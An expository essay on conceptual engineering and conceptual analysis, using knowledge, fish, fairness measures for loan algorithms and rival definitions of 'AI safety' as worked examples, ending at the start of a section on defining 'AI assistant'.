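# Conceptual engineering and the definition of AI safety

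## What is conceptual engineering, and how does it differ from conceptual analysis?

Conceptual engineering is the work of designing concepts, judging how well they serve their purposes and getting people to use the better ones. Its aim is to find the concepts people ought to use, whereas conceptual analysis, the older and more familiar method in philosophy, aims to describe the concepts they already have. Philosophers have applied both methods to knowledge, truth, race and marriage, and more recently to AI safety, the research field concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. People in that field disagree about its boundaries.

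Whether a piece of research counts as AI safety depends on how the field is defined. Suppose a team runs thousands of invented applications through a company's hiring software and finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men. Suppose also that a philosopher writes a paper, with no experiments or code, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI system would have reason to seize control from the people running it. People who think of AI safety as work on catastrophes from future systems will count the philosopher's paper but not the hiring study. People who think of it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that finds and manages hazards in engineered systems, can include the hiring study but not the paper, which uses none of that discipline's methods. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) defends a broader view that includes both, on which any research that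 aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field.

The dispute is only about which field each piece belongs to, and either could be good or bad research. But the classification affects practical decisions. A foundation with an AI safety programme has to decide whether the hiring team may apply, a conference organiser has to decide whether to send the takeover paper to reviewers, and a ministry filling an advisory board has to decide who is an expert. Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on the sociology of science for the point that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which new ideas they take seriously. These effects get stronger as the boundaries become established in journals, departments and funding lines.

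### Words, concepts, definitions and extensions

People arguing about "AI safety" can easily confuse four things. The word is the string of letters. The concept is a way of sorting things in thought, so someone with the concept of poison separates some substances from everything else. A definition states the conditions under which the concept applies. The extension is the set of things the concept applies to, which for poison includes arsenic, cyanide and substances that no chemist has yet tested.

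Words, concepts and definitions often don't match up. "Bank" is one word for two concepts, while "snow" and "Schnee" are two words for one. Most people can tell chairs from stools but could not define either. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and even about whether they exist. In the handbook chapter *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, Eklund argues that conceptual engineering can proceed despite this disagreement, because the question "which concepts should we have?" can often be replaced with "which things should we have words for?"

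In AI research, the use of the words "alignment" and "safety" has changed while the work they describe has stayed the same. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a blog post on the history of the two labels, recounts a conversation with a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The post's author remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The research itself need not have changed in that time.

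A change of belief is not a change of concept either. Suppose new evidence came in that biased hiring software does far more damage than anyone had thought. Researchers might move money towards it without sorting anything differently. Eklund marks this by distinguishing a concept from a conception, meaning someone's overall view of the thing in question. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) applies a similar distinction to AI safety: a critic can reject one conception of it, with a particular stance on the place of human-level AI in history, and keep the general concept. (Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "conception" differently, for rival definitions of the field.)

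### Analysis at work on "knowledge"

The standard demonstration of conceptual analysis starts with a proposed definition. A person knows a proposition exactly when

1. the proposition is true,
2. the person believes it, and
3. the person has good reason to believe it.

On this analysis, each condition is necessary for knowledge, and together they are sufficient, so anyone who meets all of them has knowledge. A critic can therefore challenge it by finding knowledge that lacks one of the conditions, or a case that meets all of them but isn't knowledge.

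Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) is an example of conceptual analysis. In one of its cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it (1000-Word Philosophy, *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge*, 2014), and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he was right by luck.

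The obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false one. This excludes Smith's belief, which he inferred from the falsehood that Jones would be hired. But it doesn't exclude the case of a driver who passes through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. She believes that it is a barn, and her belief is true, well supported and free of any false step in reasoning. Many philosophers still deny that she knows it. A defender of the definition must either revise it again or argue that she does know, and philosophers have been debating such cases and repairs for sixty years.

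In conceptual analysis, judgments about cases are the evidence, and a definition has to fit them. An engineer considering Smith's case would first ask what a concept of knowledge is for. Suppose its purpose is to pick out people whose word others can rely on. Then Smith should not count as knowing, because someone who is right by that sort of accident is likely to mislead others next time. This verdict matches Gettier's, but the reason for it is the concept's purpose, and a different purpose might lead to a different verdict. Eklund imagines an engineer who concludes that a related concept, "knowledge*", matters for judging people's beliefs rather than knowledge itself, and who then studies knowledge*.

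### Chalmers's stages and distinctions

In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020), the philosopher David Chalmers defines conceptual engineering as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. He started from engineering associations' definitions of "engineering", which share the idea of using knowledge to design, build and analyse things. He then replaced things with concepts and avoided the word "analyse" because philosophers already use it for something else.

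To design a concept is to specify it, whether by a definition, by the inferences it should allow or by a few model cases. To evaluate it is to assess how well it does the jobs people want it to do. To implement it is to use it and get others to use it. For AI safety, the design might be a single sentence defining the field as research that aims to reduce harm. Evaluation would mean working out how sorting research that way would affect the field's grants and its understanding of itself. Implementation would mean that funders and conference organisers actually sort research that way. The stages run in a loop, as they do in software development, and Chalmers counts any one of them alone as conceptual engineering. He thinks design is fairly easy and implementation very hard.

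*A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) gives a similar account and lists possible responses to a defective concept: abandon it, improve it, replace it for certain purposes, or do nothing and live with the defect. Because doing nothing is an option, showing that the present concept of AI safety is vague or lopsided does not by itself justify changing it.

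Chalmers also distinguishes making a new concept from repairing an old one. Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018) had treated conceptual engineering as repair, and Chalmers replies that nobody would define bridge engineering as the improvement of deficient bridges. Some of the best work in philosophy introduced new concepts, such as epistemic injustice, which Miranda Fricker developed for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. The distinction can blur when something new is built to replace something old. New York built a new Tappan Zee Bridge beside the old one to replace it, and Chalmers counts that kind of replacement as repair.

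His other distinction concerns the word. An engineer can attach the concept to a word already in use ("homonymous" engineering, in Chalmers's vocabulary) or find a different one ("heteronymous"). The two distinctions cross:

| | Existing word | New word or phrase |
|---|---|---|
| **New concept** | "Supervenience", which had an unrelated meaning before philosophers took it over | "Implicature", Paul Grice's name for what a speaker conveys without stating it |
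| **Repaired concept** | "Marriage", extended to same-sex couples | "Access consciousness", Ned Block's name for one strand of the muddled concept of consciousness |

The choice of word matters a lot in practice, even though in theory a new word can express anything an old one can. "Marriage" carries legal rights and social standing that "civil union" never had, so people who wanted same-sex couples to have those things had reason to fight for the old word. But giving an old word a new meaning causes confusion while both meanings are in use, and people who are used to the old meaning resist the change.

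Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose revising the concept of AI safety while keeping the term. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a letter written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, instead favors replacing "AI safety" with "responsible AI", on the grounds that language shapes thought. The harms it aims to eliminate include deepfake pornography, misinformation and unsafe medical diagnoses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work against all of these as AI safety research, so the two proposals may disagree little about which harms deserve attention, but a great deal about what to call the work.

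A designer also has to specify who should use the concept and where. Eklund points to Kevin Scharp, who holds that the concept of truth is inconsistent and proposes two replacements for it, but only for certain kinds of theoretical work. Everyone else can keep using the ordinary concept. Similarly, a grant committee could adopt its own definition of AI safety without changing how newspapers use the term.

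### From Carnap's fish to Haslanger's three projects

Philosophers were creating and revising concepts long before they had a name for it. Today's conceptual engineers most often claim the logician Rudolf Carnap as their predecessor. He called his method explication and described its task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

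*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) reconstructs explication as a procedure with two phases. The explicator first clarifies the old concept by choosing one use of a possibly ambiguous word and marking it out informally, with examples of what clearly does and does not fall under it. Exactness is neither possible nor necessary at this point. The explicator then introduces the new concept by explicit rules, in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it.

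Carnap's example of explication was the concept of fish. The everyday concept works for a fishmonger, and it once covered whales and, according to Gustafsson (2007), seals. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes whales, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Carnap labelled the new concept *piscis*, which Gustafsson notes was meant to prevent confusion. In Chalmers's terms, this was a repair with a new word. The new definition doesn't match how people used to talk about whales, but zoologists wanted a class of animals about which they could state general truths, and a class that included both mackerel and whales was bad for that. Carnap judged a replacement by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. These are all matters of degree, so there is no single correct explication, only better and worse ones for a purpose, and several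 can coexist.

Carnap wrote of linguistic engineering but never used the phrase "conceptual engineering". Philosophers often credit the phrase to Simon Blackburn's *Think* (1999). Chalmers traces it to Richard Creath, who applied it to Carnap in his 1990 edition of Carnap's correspondence with W. V. Quine. Eklund also traces it to Creath but gives the date as 1991. The label spread in the 2010s, along with "conceptual ethics", the name Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett prefer for the evaluative part of the work.

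Carnap wanted better concepts in order to build better theories, and Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who works on gender and race, wanted them to serve justice as well. She also gave a clear account of how the various methods relate. In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger (2005) distinguishes three projects that might answer the question "What is knowledge?"

The conceptual project, which Gettier disrupted, is to identify our concept of knowledge by reflecting on cases and principles. The descriptive project is to start from agreed samples of knowledge, such as a child's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4 or a scientist's that E = mc², and investigate what they have in common. Chemists did this with gold and found that it is the element with atomic number 79, which they could not have learned by reflecting on the word. The ameliorative project is to work out the point of having the concept, and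 which concept would serve that point best.

Haslanger's own ameliorative proposal for "woman" is the most discussed example in the literature. Roughly, a woman is someone whom society subordinates on the basis of bodily features that it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Haslanger offered this as a concept that would help people see and fight a kind of oppression, not as an account of what English speakers have in mind when they use the word. Katharine Jenkins objected that it seems to exclude trans women. Eklund answers that this objection bears mainly on the label, because the same concept would have caused much less trouble under a made-up word. Whether or not Eklund is right, the example suggests that the choice of word matters.

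The full title of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper ends with "What Do We Want It to Be?", which echoes the title of Haslanger's 2000 paper on gender and race. Their project is partly descriptive, since they look for what the central examples of AI safety research have in common, and partly ameliorative, since they want the concept to help reduce harm.

### Both methods on the word "safe"

A conceptual analyst might first define a safe thing, in the ordinary sense of the word, as one that cannot cause harm. But people call a well-kept lift safe while knowing that lifts have killed passengers, so the impossibility of harm is not necessary for safety. The analyst might then define a safe thing as one that is unlikely to cause harm. A dam above a town with a one in a hundred chance of bursting this year meets this definition, but nobody who knew the figure would call it safe. The definition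 therefore has to account for how severe the harm would be.

The analyst concludes, roughly, that a thing is safe in a given use when the people exposed to it could reasonably accept its risk if they knew the facts, where risk covers both how likely the harm is and how bad. Their actual acceptance isn't enough, because builders and tenants accepted asbestos for decades when it was unsafe. The definition is vague, but probably rightly so, because the ordinary concept is vague too and people expect much less risk from a toy than from a motorcycle.

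A conceptual engineer starts by asking who needs the concept and for what. Suppose city inspectors must decide every year which lifts may carry passengers. They need a concept of a safe lift that they will all apply in the same way, before any accident, using evidence they can gather in an afternoon. "Has passed a load test and a brake test in the past twelve months" fits this purpose much better than "risk that informed passengers could reasonably accept", which the inspectors could not apply under these conditions.

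Suppose a lift is in perfect order, but its owner forgot to book the inspection. It is safe by the analyst's definition but not by the inspectors'. If the inspectors had been trying to say what "safe" means in English, this one lift would refute them. But they were trying to give the city a workable rule, and theirs is one that owners cannot argue with, though it leaves this lift idle for a week. A run of accidents in lifts that had passed inspection would, however, count against the inspectors' concept.

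The Effective Altruism Forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, it calls an AGI safe if the risk that its release kills over a billion people is at most 50%. This fails as conceptual analysis because no one uses "safe" that way, but it does serve a purpose as conceptual engineering. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the chance of universal death below near-certainty, and a very low standard for safety separates that part of the problem from what comes after it.

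A minister who hears that a system is "safe" will take the word in its ordinary sense and act accordingly, even if specialists have redefined it. A new term would have avoided this problem. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, wants a definition that helps people agree on what counts as safe use of AI, and thinks swift and sustained progress is unlikely until they do. A threshold that only specialists would recognise as safety cannot produce that agreement.

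### Why the engineer needs the analyst

None of this lets the engineer skip the question of what people mean now. Carnap's own work on confirmation is a good warning. Scientists often remark that some evidence confirms a hypothesis, and it sounds like one concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, he came to separate two. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence. Then "E confirms H" can mean either of these:

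- P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold, say 0.9, so the hypothesis is now likely to be true;
- P(H | E) is greater than P(H), so the evidence has raised its probability.

A hypothesis can gain support and still be probably false, as when its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20, or lose support and still be probably true, as when its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. This happened because some of the assumptions concern whether a hypothesis's probability is above a threshold, and others concern whether evidence increases it. Carnap admitted that he had failed to distinguish these two concepts in places in his own first edition. Anyone who tried to improve "the concept of confirmation" without noticing the difference would have been treating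 two concepts as one.

Safety can also be understood as a matter of degree or as a threshold. New brakes can make a car safer without making it safe. Similarly, AI research can substantially reduce the risk from a system while leaving that risk far above any acceptable level. A definition of the field has to make clear whether it requires greater safety or an acceptable level of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini require only that research aim at preventing or reducing harm.

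Asking people what they mean is not always enough to find out which concept they are using. At Haslanger's son's school, the rule was that a pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was tardy. One morning when they were running late, he told her that nobody was ever tardy on Wednesdays, because his teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet that day until after the first period. Haslanger calls the concept in the rule book the manifest concept, the one that people believe they apply. The operative concept is the one that explains how they in fact sort cases. Reflecting on the word "tardy" is enough to identify the 8:25 rule, but finding the Wednesday exception requires observing what happens in the classroom.

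This matters for AI safety because, if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, many researchers would agree that their field is about reducing harm from AI but still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it. A conceptual engineer who asked them only for a definition would get a good one and conclude that the concept didn't need fixing.

### Was analysis always partly revision?

Some philosophers will find this contrast too sharp, because good analysts have always done more than record how people talk. Their usual method is to adjust principles to fit judgments about cases, and judgments to fit principles, until the two agree, which always means discarding some judgments. Brun even lists the justified-true-belief account of knowledge as an example of explication, though he concedes that defending this reading would take case studies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies explication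 as "transformative" analysis. Haslanger herself says that her three projects cannot stay entirely distinct.

"The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is hard to classify as conceptual analysis or conceptual engineering. Clark and Chalmers described Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, and wrote that people ought to use the notion of belief so that Otto counts as believing what is written there. Cappelen treats this as a model of conceptual engineering. Chalmers is less sure, because he and Clark thought the word "belief" already covered Otto. They included the "ought" for readers who wanted to argue about the word.

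A paper can both analyse a concept and engineer one, sometimes in the same sentence, but different evidence bears on each task. If Clark and Chalmers were describing the present concept of belief, it counts against them that most people, on reflection, refuse to say that Otto's notebook holds his beliefs. If they were recommending a concept, that refusal matters only to the extent that it makes the concept less useful, and the test is whether psychology explains more when it counts notebook entries as beliefs. Similarly, a dictionary-maker in 1700 who excluded whales from "fish" would have been wrong about English, but a zoologist who did so would not have made that mistake, because the zoologist would have been recommending a way to classify animals.

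The same goes for the hiring study. The objection that AI safety researchers mostly do not count such work as theirs is about the present concept. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept it, and they argue for something close to it themselves. They can still hold that researchers ought to count such work, but they then need a different kind of evidence. Eklund points out that which concept best serves a practical aim seems to be an empirical question about what happens when people use one concept rather than another, and philosophers have no special training in answering it.

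## What makes one concept better than another?

Conceptual engineers mostly agree that one concept is better than another only for some purpose. They disagree about which purposes count and how much of the old concept a replacement has to keep. Carnap's requirements for explication are the usual starting point. He had scientific theories in mind, though, and researchers need other things from the concepts that define their field.

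### Carnap's four requirements

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap listed four things to look for in a replacement:

1. **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
2. **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern its use and connect it to the other concepts of a theory.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It allows people to state many general truths, which are empirical laws in science and theorems in logic.
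4. **Simplicity.** Its definition, and the laws that mention it, are as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Simplicity comes last and mostly decides between candidates that do about equally well on the rest. Similarity and fruitfulness often conflict, as they did when physicists replaced the everyday concept of warmth with temperature, another of Carnap's examples. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it because it draws heat out of the hand faster. Most people would say the railing is colder, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Temperature departs from the everyday concept here, but it gives physicists exact rules of measurement and lets them state laws they couldn't state in terms of how warm things feel, such as the law that a gas at constant pressure expands in proportion to its absolute temperature.

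Similarity to the old concept may still matter even if fruitfulness can outweigh it. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that a distinction that has worked well in ordinary life for generations must mark something, though he added that ordinary language "is not the last word". Cappelen, who discusses Austin in a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020), has less respect for inherited concepts. Languages developed in a messy way that nobody controlled, and he thinks it would be amazing if they had given every word the best possible meaning at the first attempt.

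How closely a replacement must match the original concept depends on what people want it for. Quine advised identifying the functions that make an unclear expression worth troubling about, devising a clear substitute that fills them, and treating the expression's other features as "don't-cares". Anil Gupta's example is the logician's "if". In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if Ana jumps off this roof, she will fly" is true as long as Ana never jumps. This definition of "if" works well for checking proofs but would be terrible for advising Ana.

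Exactness also matters more to some people than to others. Queloz (2022) argues in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* that conceptual engineers have to show the users of a concept why they should accept it, and that greater precision or consistency generally won't persuade people who weren't already looking for them. A physicist wants exact concepts because her work depends on them. A grants officer who thinks she can recognize a safety project without an exact definition may have no use for one unless rejected applicants start to appeal.

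### Three criteria for a field of research

People use the concept of AI safety to decide what to fund, publish, read and regulate, not to state laws. Three criteria cover what they need from it: descriptive accuracy, normative usefulness and fit with practice. Descriptive accuracy combines Carnap's similarity with the explanatory side of fruitfulness. Normative usefulness is fruitfulness in the wider sense of doing some good. Fit with practice includes exactness and simplicity, because both help people apply a concept in their work.

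Descriptive accuracy is how well a proposed concept keeps the clear cases and explains what they share. A list of every paper that safety researchers now accept as safety research would keep all the clear cases, but it would not explain what they share or help classify new papers. The evidence includes what people in the field say about particular pieces of research and what they do when nobody is asking them for a definition, such as which papers their workshops accept, whom they cite and what their funders pay for. A definition does better still if it correctly classifies some cases that its designers had not considered.

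A concept can describe a practice accurately and still be a poor one to use. At Haslanger's son's school, "arrives after 8:25, except on Wednesdays" captured which pupils the class actually treated as late, but it didn't encourage punctuality on Wednesdays.

A proposed concept is normatively useful to the extent that using it advances the goals people want it to serve. The ideal test would have two similar foundations run safety programmes under different definitions for ten years, then compare how much work each had funded that made AI systems less harmful. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, so people argue instead from plausible mechanisms, such as the effect of a field's boundaries on what its members read. These arguments are much weaker evidence than a comparison, and people can easily find one for whichever definition they already prefer.

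It also matters whose goals a concept serves. Cappelen and Plunkett ask whether a concept should answer to the goals people have or to the goals they ought to have, since some people have immoral goals. A company might want a definition of AI safety that covers its own product tests and leaves out its critics' research. Even if the definition served that goal perfectly, that would give no one else a reason to adopt it. When people have good but different goals, a concept's usefulness depends on whose goals get priority.

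A concept can be useful without being accurate. Suppose faulty medical AI caused most of the harm from AI this year. A ministry might do a lot of good by defining AI safety research as the testing of medical AI, and its staff could apply the definition easily. But the definition would exclude most clear cases of AI safety research, including research on keeping highly capable systems under human control.

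Fit with practice is how well researchers, funders and regulators can apply a proposed concept in their work. This is the easiest of the three to test. Two reviewers can sort the same hundred abstracts separately, then compare how often they agreed, how long they took and what information they lacked. They should also check how easily an applicant could make an unrelated project appear to qualify.

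A funder who wants to reduce harm might like to define AI safety research as research that will reduce harm from AI. No reviewer could apply this definition, because nobody knows in advance which projects will work. It would also exclude careful safety research that turned out not to reduce harm. Reviewers would almost always agree on whether a paper has "AI safety" in its title, but a definition based on titles would include marketing material and miss much of the field.

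The criteria overlap somewhat. A concept that fits practice so badly that nobody can apply it won't be very useful, and even one that people could easily apply is of no use if they decline to adopt it.

### Does a revised concept change the subject?

In a 1963 essay, P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's kind of revision misses the point of philosophical questions, because even a good scientific substitute for an everyday concept doesn't help someone who is puzzled about the everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

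The objection is obviously right in extreme cases. As Cappelen and Plunkett put it, someone who replaces the concept of a cow with that of a fox has just started talking about foxes, not improved the concept of a cow. Smaller revisions can also cause trouble. Philosophers have long argued over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later. If some of them adopt a new concept of free will and conclude that it is compatible, others can still deny this in the old sense, and the two groups will seem to disagree when they are only using "free will" differently.

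The same thing could happen with AI safety. Suppose that 500 people work on preventing AI catastrophes and 5,000 work on AI harms of all kinds. A donor with catastrophes in mind asks whether AI safety is neglected, and an adviser who uses a broader concept replies that 5,000 people are working on it. The reply is true, but it could lead the donor to give to something else.

One answer to Strawson is that a new concept stays on the subject if it serves the same function as the old one. After the extension to same-sex couples, "marriage" still gives legal and social recognition to two people's commitment, so it is natural to say that the subject is still marriage. This answer works less well when the old function was bad. On Haslanger's account, gender concepts help keep social hierarchies in place, and she designed her concept of woman to help dismantle them. If a concept had to keep its function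 to stay on the subject, hers would change the subject by working as she intended.

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) distinguishes a concept's actual function, which is what it does in practice, from its normative function, which is what makes it worth having. Where courts punish some groups more harshly than others, the concept of justice may in practice help sustain inequality, even though it is worth having because it can help people correct such biases. A defender of Haslanger could use this distinction to say that only the normative function has to stay the same. But then people who disagree about what a concept ought to do will also disagree about whether someone has changed the subject. Very different concepts can also share a function. Research on AI safety and research on bridge safety both help prevent deaths, but an engineer who moved from one to the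 other would have changed the subject.

Cappelen instead replies that people can stay on the same topic while the meanings of their words shift. Suppose a teacher says "Jill is smart", comparing her with her classmates, and an aunt says it too, comparing her with her cousins. They mean slightly different things by "smart", yet it is true that both said that Jill is smart. Similarly, people today may apply "family" to households that their great-grandparents would have excluded, but both generations are talking about families.

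This shows that a word's meaning can change without a change of topic. It doesn't help much in deciding when the topic has changed, because Cappelen treats sameness of topic as a basic notion and does not try to define it. Ordinary reports of what people said can also be true when the speakers meant quite different things. It may be true that a researcher who studies AI takeover and an auditor who studies biased software both said that AI safety needs more money, but a donor who acted on that report could still fund the wrong kind of work.

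Engineers could avoid the problem by leaving the old word alone. Chalmers suggests giving each of several related concepts its own subscript, so that philosophers can study freedom₁ and freedom₂ without arguing over which is really freedom. Cappelen thinks this often sacrifices too much. The Coca-Cola company would lose most of its value if it had to sell the same drink under another name, and words in public debate also have effects that a new word would lack. People who will never meet can take part in one conversation about terrorism largely because they all use the word "terrorism", and someone who used a new word for a better concept would probably fail to join in. Even the subscripts depend on the old word, since one has to start from "freedom" to know which concepts should get one.

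In the donor's case, though, something like subscripts would have taken almost no effort, since the adviser only had to say that 500 people work on AI safety in the narrow sense and 5,000 in the broad one. Strawson's objection doesn't show that revising a concept is wrong, but anyone who revises one should say which of the old questions the new concept no longer answers.

### May a concept explain less if it does more good?

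Simion (2018), in *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering*, doubts that practical benefits can make up for a loss of understanding. Her main example is the concept of deer, which covers red, roe, fallow and muntjac deer. Up to 90% of roe deer die in their first year, and if hunting laws treat all deer alike, then classing roe deer as deer may make things worse for them. Should people therefore stop counting them as deer? Some readers will say yes, so Simion adds a stranger case. Suppose that excluding red deer would, through some odd chain of causes, help bumblebees to live longer, which would help farmers because bees pollinate crops. This benefit seems to have nothing to do with whether the new concept is a good concept of deer. (Nor does either case really require a new concept. A law that mentions roe deer by name could protect them.)

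Philosophers call a benefit like this a reason of the wrong kind. If a demon will punish people unless they desire a cup of mud, they have a reason to desire it, but the threat doesn't make the mud any more desirable. Simion argues that the function of a concept is to represent the world, as the function of a knife is to cut. A blunt knife is a bad knife because it cuts badly, even if it is the best one to keep in a house with small children.

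Simion does not want to prevent all revision. Most engineers start by looking for a defect, but she sees no reason to leave a good concept alone when a better one is available. Her rule is that people should improve a concept if and only if

- they have most reason to do so, all things considered, and
- the change involves no epistemic loss, meaning that it does not leave them knowing less about the world.

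She grants that if millions of lives were at stake, it would be permissible to revise a perfectly accurate concept, even if some knowledge were lost. But she denies that the revised concept would be better.

If people may use the concept that saves lives, as this concedes, it matters much less whether it is better "as a concept". One could also keep the biologists' concept of deer for biology and adopt another for conservation law. Simion replies that practical and epistemic reasons can also conflict within a single context, and that purely local changes may not count as engineering. A family that starts calling a cup of tea "deer", for example, hasn't engineered the concept of deer. The comparison is unconvincing, because a legislature that defined "deer" for one statute would change how hunters, wardens and courts sort animals, which is the sort of change a conceptual engineer wants.

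The case for counting practical benefits is strongest where a concept helps to create the things it describes. McKenna (2018), in *No Epistemic Trouble for Engineering 'Woman'*, gives the examples of "husband" and "wife". If people applied these concepts differently for long enough, the roles might change, so the concepts shape the social world as well as representing it. Simion had argued in a second article that Haslanger's concept of woman malfunctions because it fails to pick out all women. McKenna replies that this objection fails for social concepts like this one but would still work against attempts to engineer concepts that merely represent the world. Podosky (2018), in *Ideology and normativity*, similarly amends Simion's rule to allow epistemic loss when the new concept can make itself accurate by influencing the world.

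Simion is already permissive about changing such concepts. If changing the concept of money would also change the institution of money, the new concept is unlikely to misrepresent it. She would accept the change even for a small improvement in the price of tomatoes in New York, provided it did no greater harm elsewhere.

The way people classify a field of research also partly shapes it. If journals and funders counted studies of biased hiring software as AI safety for twenty years, the people who wrote them might train with other safety researchers and share their methods. The broader concept might then describe the field better than the narrow one. But the redefinition might also fail, leaving a concept that was inaccurate and did no good. Anyone who relies on Podosky's amendment therefore needs evidence that the change would last.

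Díaz-León, in another chapter of the Oxford collection, argues that moral considerations already have a place in purely descriptive work. To find out what a term refers to, a philosopher starts from clear examples and looks for the shared property that best explains them. But different communities may offer different examples. Some apply "woman" to all trans women and others do not, and there can be moral reasons for starting from one usage rather than the other. The best explanation also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A biologist explaining reproduction and a feminist theorist explaining oppression could start from the same examples and find different properties important. If two properties explain the examples equally well, Díaz-León would use moral and political reasons to choose between them.

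Philosophers also disagree about what explanatory merit is. One common view is that a concept is better for inquiry when the property it picks out is more natural. This would explain why "blue" is better than "grue", Nelson Goodman's concept of things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Pérez Carballo, writing in the same collection, argues that naturalness and epistemic merit have no such straightforward connection. If that is right, then to say what counts as epistemic loss, Simion needs more than the idea that good concepts pick out natural properties.

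Still, a moral reason for asking a question is not evidence for an answer to it. A doctor may study lung cancer instead of baldness because cancer kills people, but that reason has no bearing on what causes cancer. Similarly, practical benefits can give a funder good reason to adopt a definition of AI safety that explains somewhat less about the field, but they can't show that the field always had those boundaries.

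### Choosing a measure of fairness

People who assess the effects of AI systems have to make this kind of choice whenever they measure fairness. For example, a bank might use an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss three of the many measures an assessor might use. Demographic parity compares the share of applicants in each group who get loans. The true positive rate is the share who get loans among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share who get loans among those who would default.

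In general, these measures can't all be equal across groups. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* its true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. Then

approval rate = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, their approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂). This difference is zero only if *t* = *f*, in which case the algorithm approves defaulters at the same rate as reliable borrowers and is useless to the bank.

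Suppose that each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in the first and 40 in the second would repay, and that *t* is 90% and *f* is 10% in both. The bank approves 74 people in the first group and 42 in the second. To reach 74 in the second group without rejecting anyone it now approves, it would have to make 32 more loans. Only four of the remaining applicants would repay, so at least 28 of the new loans would end in default. Simulations by Liu and colleagues, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, show that this can hurt the group that parity was supposed to help, because a default can leave someone worse off than a refusal.

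Even with every measure reported, someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that the assessor first choose a conception of fairness (a specific interpretation of the general concept) based on what fairness is for in that setting, and then work out which features to measure and how much weight to give each.

For the loan, they use John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Since bad loans do the most damage to poor applicants, the assessor should look mainly at false positives. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may matter more, because a missed illness goes untreated. In hiring, Rawls gives priority to equality of opportunity, so the assessor should ask whether an applicant's social background has any causal effect on the decision.

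Insurance involves another choice between conceptions of fairness, an example Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take from Baumann and Loi. Health insurers sometimes charge everyone the same premium, so that healthy people share the costs of those at greater risk. Car insurers usually charge risky drivers more, and people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. The first conception requires equal and affordable premiums, while the second requires that people who pay equal premiums have equal expected claims, whichever group they belong to. If men have more accidents than women, equal average premiums would be unfair on the second conception because women would be paying for men's risks.

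All three criteria affect these choices. A lottery for jobs would satisfy demographic parity, but people would not think it a fair way to hire, so defining fairness as parity alone would be descriptively inaccurate. The simulated defaults are evidence about normative usefulness. Fit with practice is part of Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's reason for keeping fairness measures instead of having the bank directly maximise the finances of its poorest applicants. Developers already have methods for building statistical fairness measures into the training of an AI system, while long-term effects on people's finances would be much harder to include.

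Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's procedure is better at turning a conception into a measure than at choosing the conception. They think the main value of a concept of fairness is that it promotes social harmony and trust, but followers of Rawls and defenders of ordinary car insurance could both claim that their conception does this. The two views can conflict, since poor drivers with high risks might be better off if others subsidised them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect such disagreements to remain difficult and recommend that assessors state which conception they adopted and why. That opens the choice to criticism, though a bank and its critics could both follow the advice and report different numbers.

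### Defining "AI assistant"

Fairness is an old concept with plenty of agreed cases, but "AI assistant" was still a new term when Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) defined it in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They chose conceptual engineering over analysis because people were using the term loosely for many different technologies, and there might have been no single concept to analyse. They also wanted to mark out a class of systems that raise similar ethical and social questions.

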